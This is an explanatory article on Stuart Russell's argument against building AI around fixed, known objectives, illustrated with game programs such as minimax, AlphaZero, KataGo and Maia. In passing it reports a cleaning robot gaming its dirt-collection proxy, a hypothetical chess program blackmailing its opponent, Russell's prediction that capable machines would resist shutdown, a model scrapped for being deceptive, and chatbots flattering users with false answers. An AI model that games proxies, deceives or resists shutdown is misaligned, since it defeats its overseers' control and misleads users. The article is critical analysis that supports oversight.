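# Games as the model for AI systems with a fixed, known objective

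## Russell's argument and the terms it uses

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems work towards an objective that people chose in advance, such as winning a chess game or finding the shortest route between two towns. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that this works for games and route-finding, where the task defines success, but fails once machines act in the wider world, where nobody can write down everything that matters. He proposes that machines should be uncertain about what people want and should learn it from them. For decades Russell taught the approach he now criticises, and more than 1,500 universities use the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, according to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*.

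### Agents, objectives and search

In AI research, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, applies the term to humans, robots, corporations and even thermostats. An agent's objective is whatever its makers build or train it to achieve, and the agent need not contain a description of it. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook's first edition, give the example of a calculator's square-root function. It works well but contains no explicit description of the standard by which people judge it.

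Objectives come in four main forms. A goal test sorts outcomes into successes and failures. A completed sudoku passes if every row, column and box holds each digit once, and no correct grid is better than another. A cost is a total that the agent tries to keep small, such as the travel time for a route planned by a satellite navigation system. The navigation system also needs a goal test that checks whether the route reaches the destination, because staying at home would take the least time.

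A reward is a number that the agent receives as it goes along. The slides for Drake University's *CS143*, an AI course from spring 2026, suggest a scheme for a robot vacuum cleaner: one point per clean square at each time step, minus one per move. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems on rewards, the system looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected value of

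r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is usually a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a point that arrives two steps from now counts as 0.81 of a point today.

A utility is a number assigned to each outcome as a whole, which lets an agent weigh risks and conflicting aims. Suppose a bus always takes 40 minutes, while a train takes 25 minutes nine times in ten and 90 minutes otherwise. The train averages 31.5 minutes, so an agent that minimises expected minutes takes the train. Now suppose the traveller has a job interview in an hour, and assigns a utility of 10 to arriving in 25 minutes, 9 to arriving in 40 minutes and −50 to missing the interview. The train's expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, against 9 for the bus, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes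 the bus.

An agent can find actions that serve its objective by search, which means examining possible sequences of future actions and picking a good one. A navigation program considers the roads out of each junction, adds up the minutes and keeps the quickest route to the right address. The number of possibilities grows fast, and three choices at each of ten junctions make 59,049 routes. Game programs face the same growth, with an opponent choosing every second move. The classic minimax procedure and DeepMind's AlphaZero both tackle this problem. Search algorithms take the objective as given and don't check whether minutes or wins are the right thing to count. Russell describes efficient exploration as the key issue in all such algorithms.

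The objectives given to AI systems are often only proxies, measurable stand-ins for what the designer wants. In a footnote, Russell and Norvig give the example of a cleaning robot whose designer measures success by the amount of dirt it picks up. A clever robot will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. The designer wanted a clean floor, but that is harder to measure than the weight of dirt collected. Scoring the floor's cleanliness helps, but it still leaves out noise and electricity use, which Russell and Norvig would include in a more sophisticated measure.

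### The standard model

The standard model is Russell's name for building machines that optimise a fixed objective. People supply the objective, and the machine treats it as fully known and works out how to achieve it. In *What Is AI?*, the opening section of their textbook's fourth edition, Russell and Norvig find the same pattern outside AI. Control theorists minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise a loss function, and economists describe decision makers who maximise utility.

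The standard model allows for imperfect optimisation and uncertainty about the world, but not for uncertainty about the objective. Finding the exactly optimal action takes too much computation in any complex environment, so Russell and Norvig treat acting well with limited time as a refinement of the model. A self-driving car built this way can assign a probability to the shape ahead being a pedestrian, but for how much its passenger dislikes hard braking, it uses a number fixed by the designer.

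### The premises

Russell's case rests on several claims, which could turn out true or false separately.

Russell begins with AI researchers' definition of intelligence as success in achieving given objectives. He traces the idea from Aristotle's remark that "We deliberate not about ends, but about means" through the mathematics of expected value and utility to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave rational choice an axiomatic basis in 1944. AI adopted this notion when it emerged in the 1940s and 1950s. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon took a different approach with their General Problem Solver, an early program that they wanted to follow the same reasoning steps as human subjects, not just reach correct answers. According to the textbook account, the rational-agent approach prevailed for most of the field's history.

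The definition fits current systems less neatly, and Russell is among those who think so. At a summit on 14 November 2026, he said that researchers had pursued rational behaviour from the late 1950s until about 2020 and then "started just imitating human beings", as quoted by Hindustan Times. A language model learning to predict text does minimise a loss function, so its training technically falls under the standard model, but predicting the next word is hardly a task that anyone wanted done for its own sake. Objectives of the older kind return later in training. In *TI pioneer*, a November 2026 interview with the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, Russell says that developers follow the imitation stage with reinforcement learning on feedback from people or other AI systems.

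Russell next claims that games and path-finding problems come with the objective built in. The rules of chess define which final positions are wins, so a person who sets up a chess program doesn't have to work out what they want from the game. In 1995, Russell and Norvig listed desirable qualities for an automated taxi, covering the correct destination, fuel, wear and tear, trip time, traffic laws, other drivers, safety, comfort and profit. They noted that some of these conflict. The taxi's designer has no rulebook for deciding, for example, how many minutes of delay a smoother ride is worth.

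Russell then claims that AI's methods take the objective as known. As evidence, he points to the 1980s, when researchers accepted that a machine cannot be sure of the current state of the world or of what its actions will do, and built probabilistic tools to handle that uncertainty. They still assumed perfect knowledge of the objective, even for problems such as recommending medical treatment, where patients, families, doctors, insurers and taxpayers all have preferences that the machine does not know at the outset. The first edition supports his claim, because its classification of environments leaves out whether the agent knows what people want. The five properties it uses are whether the agent can observe everything relevant, whether outcomes are predictable, whether experience divides into separate episodes, whether the world stays the same while the agent thinks, and whether there are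 finitely many distinct moves. Chess without a clock has four of the five, and taxi driving has none. Russell's claim could be true even if the assumption did not come from games, and he himself traces it more to philosophy and economics than to chess.

In *What Is AI?* Russell and Norvig return to the self-driving car to show how hard it is to state a real goal completely. Driving along any road carries some risk of injury, so a car with a strict goal of safety would stay in the garage. The designer has to trade progress against risk, and then decide how much the car may annoy other drivers or shake up its passenger. An instruction to drive to the airport specifies almost none of this. Russell has made the claim at different strengths. The textbook says that complete specification becomes "more and more difficult" outside artificial tasks, while Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence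 Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports him arguing that it is impossible to include and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat. The weaker claim is enough for his argument, because in *If We Succeed* he concludes that deploying a machine is irrational if there is "a significant possibility" that its objective diverges from ours.

Russell argues that a divergence matters more as the machine becomes more capable. The passages from his and Norvig's fourth edition that *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces state without qualification that a wrong objective has worse consequences the more intelligent the system is. That looks too strong as a general law, because a better chess program that can only move pieces wins more games and does no other harm. Harm grows with capability when the machine can also affect things that its objective leaves out, and their own example,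 a chess player intelligent enough to blackmail its opponent, depends on this. Russell grants the point in another form when he describes the standard model as a special case, valid where people can completely specify the objectives relevant to the machine's scope of action. He gave an example in an October 2026 interview, which InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) summarises in Ukrainian. A robot that can only roll around a laboratory may safely obey an order to go to the lift, because people can foresee most of what might follow.

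In a laboratory or a simulator, researchers who find a mistake in the objective can reset the system, correct the objective and try again. Russell and Norvig argue that they can no longer do this once the system operates in the real world. OpenAI still had this option in autumn 2026, when it scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned, as The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports. After release, a company can still withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot undo what the model has already done. It cannot withdraw an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. According to Russell in Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), nobody can contain such software after distribution. He also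 expects sufficiently capable machines with fixed objectives to resist being switched off, since a machine that is off achieves nothing. That would prevent companies from withdrawing even the models on their own servers, but it is a prediction about the machines' behaviour and needs its own evidence.

Russell concludes that a machine should pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what they are. He and Norvig write that such a machine has an incentive to act cautiously, ask permission, learn from what people do and defer to human control. Russell and his colleagues study this idea using assistance games, models in which a person and a machine share one payoff that only the person knows at the start.

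Russell acknowledges that uncertainty about the objective would change very little on its own. Suppose a machine that makes drinks assigns a 70% probability to a guest preferring tea and 30% to coffee, and either mistake would disappoint the guest equally. If the machine can't find out which the guest prefers, it makes tea, just as it would if its fixed objective were "make tea". Mathematically, it can average over the possible objectives and treat the average as the real one. This fails when the machine can learn more before it acts, because the averaged objective leaves out the value of asking the guest. Russell's proposal therefore differs from the standard model in that the machine receives information about preferences while it is running.

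The premises also give stronger reasons to reject fixed objectives than to make machines uncertain about their objectives. Someone who accepted them all could still prefer to restrict what machines can do, or to stop building more capable ones, a possibility the fourth edition raises. The case for uncertainty depends on showing that it produces better behaviour.

### Russell's statements from 1995 to 2026

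Russell came to this position after he and Norvig had written a book that taught the other one. In the first edition, which he dates to 1994 but which has a 1995 copyright line, they insisted on a performance measure "imposed by some authority", meaning outside observers who set the standard of success. He told ERR that he failed at the time to notice what he now calls the standard model. The framework covered the research of the day very well. A route-finder succeeded if it found the shortest path to the destination, a game program if it won, and a robot if it picked up the cup. He also said that the first edition already contained examples of the problem, such as its robot vacuum cleaner. The footnote about the imported dirt is on the same page as the definition of a performance measure.

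By 2014 Russell was speaking of aligning machines' objectives with human ones. In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book for general readers, he set out three principles as the alternative to a fixed, known objective. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences; it is initially uncertain what they are; and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

In April 2020, the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 2020) widened the definition of an AI system so that the agent may be uncertain about the true objectives of the people it works for. The opening chapter describes the standard model as "probably not the right model in the long run". Russell and Norvig admit, however, that almost all the book's technical material still reflects that model, because almost all AI research did. The exceptions are a result about machines that allow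 people to switch them off, a treatment of assistance games, methods for inferring preferences from behaviour, and a discussion of why human preferences are hard to infer and may not be consistent. Some teaching also still uses the standard model. Slides from Drake University in 2026, for example, explain rational behaviour in terms of a fixed performance measure.

Russell's language hardened after that. In 2022 he wrote in *If We Succeed* that the standard model, "despite all its achievements, is a mistake". In an October 2026 interview with The Information, according to InternetUA's summary, he said he regretted introducing the term "alignment" because it leads people to think that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable. His proposal never relied on perfect knowledge of human objectives, so this is not an admission of defeat, although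 the interview's headline could be read as one.

Talking to ERR in November, Russell applied the argument to chatbots, which he said learn to please their users even with false answers. He again recommended uncertainty about the objective, and said that a system lacking information should put humanity's interests ahead of the individual user's. This goes beyond the simplest assistance game, which has only one person in it, and raises the question of how a machine should weigh one person's wishes against everyone else's. At the Hindustan Times summit that month, he discussed how language models might acquire objectives from their training data. The people who wrote that data want to stay alive, get rich and gain power, and Russell thinks a system that imitates them will probably acquire the same aims. A machine could then have a harmful objective that no designer wrote down.

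## How a game gives a machine its objective

A chess program needs four things from the rules: the possible positions, the legal moves in each, a test for whether the game has ended, and a payoff for each way it can end. The Laws of Chess published by FIDE (2022), the international chess federation, supply all four. Article 1.4 gives the objective, which is to attack the opponent's king so that the opponent has no legal move. Article 3 explains how the pieces move, and Article 5 lists the ways a game can end. Checkmate and resignation normally produce a winner. The game is drawn if the players agree to a draw, if the player to move has no legal move but is not in check (stalemate), or if neither side could ever give checkmate from the current position.

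A position includes more than the pieces on the board. A king that has moved and then returned to its starting square may no longer castle, so a program given only the board could not tell whether castling was legal. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), therefore also receives the castling rights, the number of times the position has occurred and the number of moves without progress (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

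Article 10.1 sets the payoffs at one point for a win, half a point for a draw and nothing for a loss, though an event's regulations can set other values. AlphaZero's designers used +1, 0 and −1, also evenly spaced. On either scale, a certain draw is worth the same as an even chance of winning or losing. A player who needs a win in the last round to take a tournament would prefer the gamble, so even in chess the standard payoffs may not match what a person wants.

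### Minimax and shortest paths

Minimax chooses a move by assuming that the opponent will make the best reply. It works backwards from finished games, using this rule for the value V of a position s:

- if the game is over, V(s) is the payoff;
- if it is the program's turn, V(s) is the highest value among the positions it can move to;
- if it is the opponent's turn, V(s) is the lowest value among the positions the opponent can move to.

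Suppose the program has two moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and the game then ends.

| Program's move | Payoffs after the two replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| Left | +1 or −1 | −1 |
| Right | 0 or +1 | 0 |

The left move wins only if the opponent blunders, and a competent opponent will choose the reply worth −1. The right move guarantees at least a draw, so the program chooses it. Replacing the payoffs with 10, 3 and 0 would not change the decision, because minimax in a game without chance depends only on how the payoffs are ranked.

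The program can reach the same decision with less work. If it examines the right move first, it establishes that it can get at least 0. When it then finds the reply worth −1 on the left, it can reject the left move without examining the other reply. This method is called alpha-beta search. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) credits it with allowing early programs to look twice as far ahead. With ten moves available at each of six turns, there are a million final positions, and by Plaat's formula any algorithm must examine at least 1,999 of them to be certain of the value. Alpha-beta comes close to that minimum when it tries good moves first. It always returns the same value as full minimax, so it saves computation without changing the objective.

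Shortest-path search has the same structure. If the program is looking for the fastest route, the remaining time at the destination is zero. Anywhere else, it is the smallest total the program can get by adding the time for one road to the remaining time from the end of that road. Suppose a driver can go by a bridge, which takes 4 minutes and leaves another 7, or by a park, which takes 6 minutes and leaves another 3. The totals are 11 and 9, so the program chooses the park even though its first stretch is slower. There is no opponent, so the program minimises at every junction, and it adds up time along the way instead of receiving a result only at the end. Russell describes the algorithms behind route-finding and game-playing as closely related.

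Route-finding differs from a game in where its objective comes from. The rules of chess define a win, but someone using a road map must choose whether to count minutes, kilometres or tolls before the objective is fully stated. In *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, the physicist Sean Carroll suggested that playing Go was more like finding a route than like driving. Russell agreed that winning at Go has a precise definition, but pointed out that a passenger going to the airport might want the shortest route or the fastest one.

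### Evaluation functions

A chess program cannot search from the opening to every possible ending, so it looks some number of moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function. The simplest version counts material, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. According to Plaat, Alan Turing proposed this combination of search and evaluation in a 1952 paper, and IBM's Deep Blue still used it to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

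Material is a proxy for the chance of winning, and it can mislead. Suppose the program's queen captures a pawn that an enemy rook defends. Immediately afterwards the program is a point ahead, but once the rook takes the queen it is eight points behind. A program that stopped searching after the first capture would walk into this. Stockfish, the open-source program that won the 2016 computer chess championship, dealt with the problem by playing out pending captures and checks before it scored a position. Silver and colleagues describe its evaluation function as a weighted sum,

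v(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

where each φ measures one feature of the position, such as material, mobility, pawn structure or the safety of the king, and each w says how much that feature counts.

The result of the game can correct these estimates. If the search finds a forced checkmate, the program plays it however much material it must give up. When only about six pieces remain, Stockfish can look up the best move in a table that programmers have computed backwards from the final positions, so it no longer needs an estimate. Developers can also change a weight and see whether the new version wins more games. Programs can learn the weights from results too. In work that Silver and colleagues review, Beal and Smith began with random piece values and improved them entirely through self-play.

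The cleaning robot in Russell and Norvig's footnote also had a proxy, the weight of dirt it collected. A chess program that overvalues its queen will lose games, but the robot's designer had provided no measure other than the weight, so the robot could keep bringing in dirt without ever receiving a bad result.

### AlphaZero's training objective

AlphaZero uses a neural network instead of a handwritten evaluation function. The network takes a position s and outputs p, a probability for each move, and v, an estimate of the final result between −1 and +1. Its parameters, θ, start with random values, so its first games are close to random play. Training repeats the following steps.

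1. For each move, the program explores 800 simulated continuations from the current position. It favours moves that the network rates as probable, moves that have led to good positions, and moves it has tried less often.
2. The share of simulations that began with each move becomes a new set of probabilities, π. The program picks its move according to π, and does the same for the other side.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the outcome z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
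4. The training algorithm adjusts θ to reduce the loss l on positions from the games.

The loss is

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term, (z − v)², makes the network better at predicting results. When the network estimates a position at 0.2, the squared error is 0.64 if the player goes on to win and 1.44 if the player loses.

The next term, −π · log p, makes the network's move probabilities resemble those from the search. Suppose there are two legal moves, and the search assigns them 70% and 30%. If the network assigns 50% to each, the term equals 0.693. It falls to its minimum of 0.611 when the network also assigns 70% and 30%. The search has looked ahead, so its probabilities are usually better than the network's first guess. By copying them, the network learns to immediately suggest moves that previously took hundreds of simulations to find.

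The last term, c‖θ‖², penalises large parameters. It is commonly used to help prevent a network from fitting accidental details of its training data, and it would be the same if the task were recognising photographs.

The win condition appears in the formula only as z, but it also affects the search, because some simulated continuations reach the end of the game and the program scores them by the rules. This influences π, so the moves that the network copies also depend on what counts as a win. The designers added one rule of their own, which was to stop chess and shogi games that went on too long and count them as draws.

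In chess, Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero on 44 million games in nine hours. It overtook Stockfish after four hours, and the fully trained version won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the other 72. Some observers disputed the match conditions, but the result showed how much a program could learn from only the rules and the outcomes of games.

However, one result per game is not much information. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, points out that when a network is trained only on who won, a loss doesn't show which part of the board was responsible. Go players place stones to surround territory, so Wu trained a program called KataGo to predict who would own each point on the board and the final score, as well as who would win. With this and several other improvements, KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of DeepMind's method, using about a fiftieth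 of the computation. Nobody had to judge the quality of play to provide the additional targets, because they came from the same final board that determined the winner.

### Why these programs cannot doubt their objective

Russell told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice, that many learning agents do not represent their objective at all. One of his examples was Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward Q(s, a) from taking action a in state s. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate towards

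r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The training software calculates r and passes it to the agent as a number. The agent's estimates change, but it never receives the rule that produced the reward. Policy search, Russell's other example, directly adjusts the agent's way of choosing actions so that it earns more reward. In neither case, he said, could the machine wonder whether its objective was the wrong one.

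AlphaZero fits this description only partly, because its program, like any minimax program, contains code that recognises checkmate and assigns a payoff to it. But none of these programs can represent uncertainty about whether people want it to win, because each has only one objective. To do so, a program would need to assign probabilities to several objectives and update them on evidence, as AssistanceZero, a later system based on AlphaZero, does. An explicit description of its objective is therefore not enough to make a machine uncertain about that objective.

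### Five features that make games suitable

In a game, the rules define winning. Claude Shannon studied chess partly because its goal is clearly defined. The definition can vary slightly between countries, as it does in Go, and Wu trained KataGo on several versions of the rules so that one network could play under any of them. But once the players agree on a version, they do not have to argue about what winning means.

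The rules of chess as an abstract game are also complete, in that they settle which moves are legal in every position, where each move leads and whether the game is over. The rules for a chess tournament are incomplete. FIDE says in its preface that the Laws "cannot cover all possible situations", and it relies on the judgement of arbiters. The difficult cases mostly concern people sitting at a board, who can knock over pieces, castle with two hands or press the clock without having moved. After some irregularities, an arbiter has to estimate how much time each player should have left. None of this can happen inside AlphaZero's simulator, which has no clock, and AlphaZero sets the probability of every illegal move to zero.

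A computer can also check a game's result almost instantly, by recognising checkmate or counting territory in Go, which is why AlphaZero could learn from millions of games without a human judge. Checking whether a move was the best one is much harder. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, calls a chessboard a "tiny, discrete, simple, well known and fully observable slice of the real world", and says that even there nobody can compute the move that maximises utility. So game researchers had a hard problem to work on even though nobody needed to question the objective.

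A player has a limited set of moves, and each one changes only the position. AlphaZero's network chooses among 4,672 possible chess moves, most of them illegal at any given time, or among 362 in Go, one for each point on the board and one for passing.

Finally, games can restart from the same position as often as the designer likes. AlphaZero could begin by playing terribly because its bad games used up only computer time, whereas a taxi that learned by making random turns in traffic would endanger people. AlphaZero's search also relies on being able to try a move, follow the consequences and take it back.

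A defined win and complete rules let the designer state the objective exactly. Easy checking and replay let the program learn from that objective, and the limited moves prevent the program from damaging anything the objective omits. Some tasks have only some of these features. Russell gave Carroll the example of a machine told to make money on the stock market. A computer can check the profit immediately, but trades affect other people and nobody can replay a past day's market. Poker, by contrast, has all five features, even though players cannot see each other's cards.

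### When people want more than a win

A precise win condition does not guarantee that winning is what the designer wants. On 23 May 2017, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point (press release in DeepMind's *Day 1*, 2017), the smallest possible margin. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis explained afterwards that AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning, not the size of its lead (VentureBeat, 2017).

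This produces narrow wins. Suppose one move gives a 99% chance of winning by half a point, and another gives a 95% chance of winning by 20 points. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, the expected values are 0.98 and 0.90, so the program plays the safer move. Spectators can therefore learn little from a small margin about how close the game was.

*SAI* (2019), a paper on a Go program of the same name, reports a test of this behaviour on a 9-by-9 board. AlphaGo was not publicly available, so the researchers used Leela Zero, a strong program built on the same principles, and had it play a weak network of their own. Two strong amateurs assessed 20 games won by Leela Zero and 20 won by a version of SAI that aimed for high scores. Leela Zero won these games by an average of 6.3 points and SAI by 16.0. The assessors found no suboptimal moves in 18 of SAI's games and 11 of Leela Zero's. Leela Zero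 still won more games overall. The experiment was small and used a weak opponent, but it supports what professional players had noticed about AlphaGo.

The same objective makes a narrow defeat no better than a heavy one. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players, by four games to one. *Wishful Thinking*, by the Go programmer Anders Kierulf, describes how AlphaGo fell behind in the game it lost and began making threats that Lee could easily answer and that lost it points. A program whose only objective is to win gains nothing by protecting its score once it is losing. That cannot fully explain the bad moves, because a threat that any competent opponent will answer doesn't improve the chance of winning either. AlphaGo must also have overestimated how likely the threats were to work.

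People who use a Go program to study their own games usually want it to care about points. Wu therefore gave KataGo a second source of utility. If x is the final lead in points, the total utility is

u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

where sign(x) is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, c sets the importance of the score, b is the width of the board, and x₀ is the lead that the program expected when it started its search. On a full-sized board, with x₀ = 0 and Wu's initial setting of c = 0.5, a win by half a point is worth about 1.01 and a win by 20 points about 1.26. For the two moves in the earlier example, the expected utilities become roughly 0.99 and 1.14. KataGo would choose the riskier move, with its larger expected lead, where a program that valued only winning would choose the safer one. Nothing in the rules of Go says that c should be 0.5, and Wu later lowered it to 0.4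 during training.

Other designers want a program that plays like a person. Chess websites have long offered weaker opponents by limiting how far a strong program can look ahead, but this does not make its mistakes resemble human ones. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested how often programs chose the move that a person had played. Versions of Stockfish with different limits matched the person's move 33% to 41% of the time, and the strongest versions best predicted the moves of almost all players, including weak ones. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero, reached 46%.

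McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's program, Maia, matched up to 52.9% of human moves. It uses a network like AlphaZero's but learned from human games instead of self-play, so the main change to AlphaZero's loss function is that the move a person made replaces the search probabilities π. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players of similar strength, and each version was most accurate for players near the level it had learned from. Adding search lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, because search helps a program find winning moves that people often miss. DeepMind had made the opposite change of objective with the first AlphaGo, when it trained a network to predict expert moves and then adjusted it through self-play to win more games.

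More recent work shows that a network's design does little to determine its objective. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) used the same architecture to predict human moves and to play strong chess. Trained on human games, it became Maia-3, which predicted 57.1% of moves on a test where the original Maia models predicted 51.6%. Trained on Leela's self-play games, it added more than 100 points to Leela's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, and helped Leela defeat Stockfish in major tournaments. *Matilda* (2026) models individual players by starting from Maia-3's predictions and trying to learn how a particular person's choices differ from those of typical players at the same level.

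The percentage of moves that match a human's is itself a proxy. A beginner practicing against a program probably wants believable mistakes and a fair chance to exploit them, but the match rate gives a routine recapture the same weight as a revealing blunder. The rules of the game define everything a designer wants from a program that only has to win a tournament, but they don't define how often a practice partner should let a beginner win.

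## Did AI take the fixed objective from games?

The historical version of Russell's argument is that AI developed through work on games, where the task defines success, and that researchers kept assuming a known objective when they moved to problems that don't define one. Early researchers certainly liked games and explained why, but it is harder to show that they got the assumption from games.

### Why early researchers chose games

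Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, admitted that a chess program might have no practical importance, but hoped it would lead to machines that could design circuits, route telephone calls, translate languages, make military decisions or orchestrate a melody. The clear goal was one of several reasons he started with chess. The problem was "sharply defined" in both its moves and its goal, it was hard without being hopeless, people thought it required thinking, and its discrete structure suited digital computers. Shannon also observed that solutions to problems such as circuit design range in quality, so a machine that designed good filters could be useful even if it missed the best ones. Unlike a filter, whose quality an engineer can measure, a melody needs someone to judge it, and a chess program doesn't help with that.

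Arthur Samuel of IBM was more explicit about the goal in 1959, when he described a checkers program that learned to play better than he could after eight to ten hours of machine play. He preferred a game to a problem "taken from life" because it removed many complications. A suitable activity, he wrote, needed a definite goal and at least one measure of progress towards it, which in checkers was the number of pieces on each side. It also needed definite, known rules, and he regretted that many economically important problems lacked them. He added that a program might in principle learn the rules, and that researchers could leave that complication until later, but he did not suggest the same for the goal. The researchers of the 1980s whom Russell criticises made the same distinction when they accepted uncertainty about the world but kept the objective fixed.

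Samuel's program could adjust the weights of many features of a position, but he had to specify that having more pieces than the opponent was good. He knew that with the sign of that term reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would make it better at giving pieces away. He described the sign as, in effect, one of the instructions that defined the machine's task.

Even in checkers, Samuel had to add to the objective set by the rules. A player with two kings against one can usually win, but many moves keep the win available without bringing it closer, and a program that checks only whether a position is winning has no basis for choosing among them. Samuel reduced the size of each score slightly for every move of delay, so the program favored quick wins and slow defeats, much as it would with a discount factor.

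Early AI researchers also worked on problems other than games. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012) lists programs that proved theorems in geometry, solved analogy puzzles from IQ tests and recognised letters. The General Problem Solver received a problem together with its goal, and its creators tried it on logic problems, according to Middlesex University's *The General Problem Solver*. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wanted their theory to predict how a problem solver performs when "handling specified tasks". A proof has no opponent, but it does have a test of success, which is whether each step follows from the rules. These researchers preferred problems with such a test, and games were the best-known examples.

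Newell and Simon (1964), in *An Example of Human Chess Play in Light of Chess Playing Programs*, also wrote that most other problem-solving programs, including theorem provers, used selective search much like that of the chess programs. They studied a man who talked aloud while he chose a chess move, and compared his reasoning with that of players in earlier research. Human players sometimes stopped to redefine the problem, deciding for instance that White now had to profit from a particular weakness. No chess program of the time did this. The players were revising their plans and still wanted to win, so this is not quite uncertainty about the objective. But it shows that a program with an unchanging final goal could leave out much of human problem solving.

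### The fruit fly of AI

Researchers came to call chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed. McCarthy (1989), one of the field's founders, credited the phrase to the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who may have used it to defend his chess program against physicists who wanted the computer time. Geneticists chose the fly because it breeds quickly and a thousand of them fit in a bottle, not because it is useful. Simon and Chase (1973), in *Skill in Chess*, made the same comparison for psychology, which they thought needed standard tasks to accumulate knowledge around.

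In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, the historian Nathan Ensmenger (2011) argues that chess affected what AI studied, as the choice of a laboratory animal affects what a science studies. He points out that checkers and Go also had clear rules and a clear winner, but chess had prestige, a standard notation, a large stock of recorded games, numerical ratings and regular tournaments. A chess program's progress could be measured numerically, while researchers working on language or deductive reasoning had no comparable measure. This was valuable in the 1970s, when a critical report for the British research council led to cuts in AI funding. Minimax programs also improved whenever computers got faster, and after one of them won the first American computer chess championships, programmers almost completely abandoned the alternatives.

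McCarthy disliked the result. His review *AI as Sport* (1997) called Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov a major sporting event as well as the end of a long engineering effort. In a passage that Ensmenger quotes, he compared computer chess to genetics if geneticists had concentrated on breeding fruit flies for racing.

Ensmenger's history is good evidence that clear scoring attracted researchers, money and attention, but weaker evidence that the rest of AI copied its objectives from chess. He complains that brute-force search had limited use in other fields. If it hardly spread, it could not have carried the assumption of a fixed objective into all of them. How far it spread is open to dispute. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose team solved checkers in 2007, cited bioinformatics and optimisation as areas where such methods had proved productive, according to American Scientist.

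Later researchers kept using games for much the same reason. Gerald Tesauro, who led the IBM team behind the backgammon program TD-Gammon, calls games "a nice, convenient test domain" in IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve*. In 2015 DeepMind tested a single learning method on 49 Atari video games, with its reward based on the score, and the following year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Some researchers had hoped that Go would lead to more general methods than chess because Go resisted brute force. Neural networks did replace handwritten evaluation, but AlphaGo still got its objective from the rules of the game.

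Even critics of games tended to overlook this. Ensmenger reports that the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought the field's obsession with games was a mistake, whichever game it picked. Brooks wanted AI to move from manipulating symbols to interacting with the physical world, but that interaction alone would not be enough for a robot to learn what people want from it.

### Older sources of the assumption

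Philosophers and mathematicians described rational action in terms of given objectives long before computers existed. Russell traces the idea from Aristotle to modern economics. In the seventeenth century, the theologian Antoine Arnauld proposed choosing the action with the best average outcome, weighted by probability. In the eighteenth, Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging utility instead of money. Von Neumann and Morgenstern later showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility. One condition is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

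The first designers of chess programs borrowed from this work. In 1948, the mathematician Norbert Wiener sketched a chess machine that would value its moves "much as von Neumann's theory would", in a passage that Newell and Simon reproduce. Shannon cited von Neumann and Morgenstern for the result that every chess position is a forced win for one side or a draw. On this evidence, ideas about rational choice shaped the game programs more than the reverse. The Computer History Museum traces the influence further back, arguing that AI's founders cared about chess because they had inherited a philosophical tradition that prized logic and problem-solving.

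Games do appear in that tradition. In the early eighteenth century, Pierre Rémond de Montmort wrote about games of chance and noted that a rational player might have to act randomly to avoid being predictable. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called their book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. But they use "game" for any situation in which several parties' decisions affect one another, including a price war, where no rules specify how a shopkeeper should weigh profit against good relations with the neighbours.

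Expected utility theory describes people who act on their own preferences, so it doesn't require one party to know another's utilities. Russell thinks AI researchers went wrong when they applied this idea of intelligence to machines, which are supposed to act on someone else's preferences.

Other technical fields adopted fixed objectives without using chess as a model. Russell names control theory, statistics and operations research in AI Podcast's *The Control Problem of Super-Intelligent AI*. An engineer designing a thermostat picks a target temperature and a penalty for missing it, and the thermostat cannot detect that the people in the room are cold.

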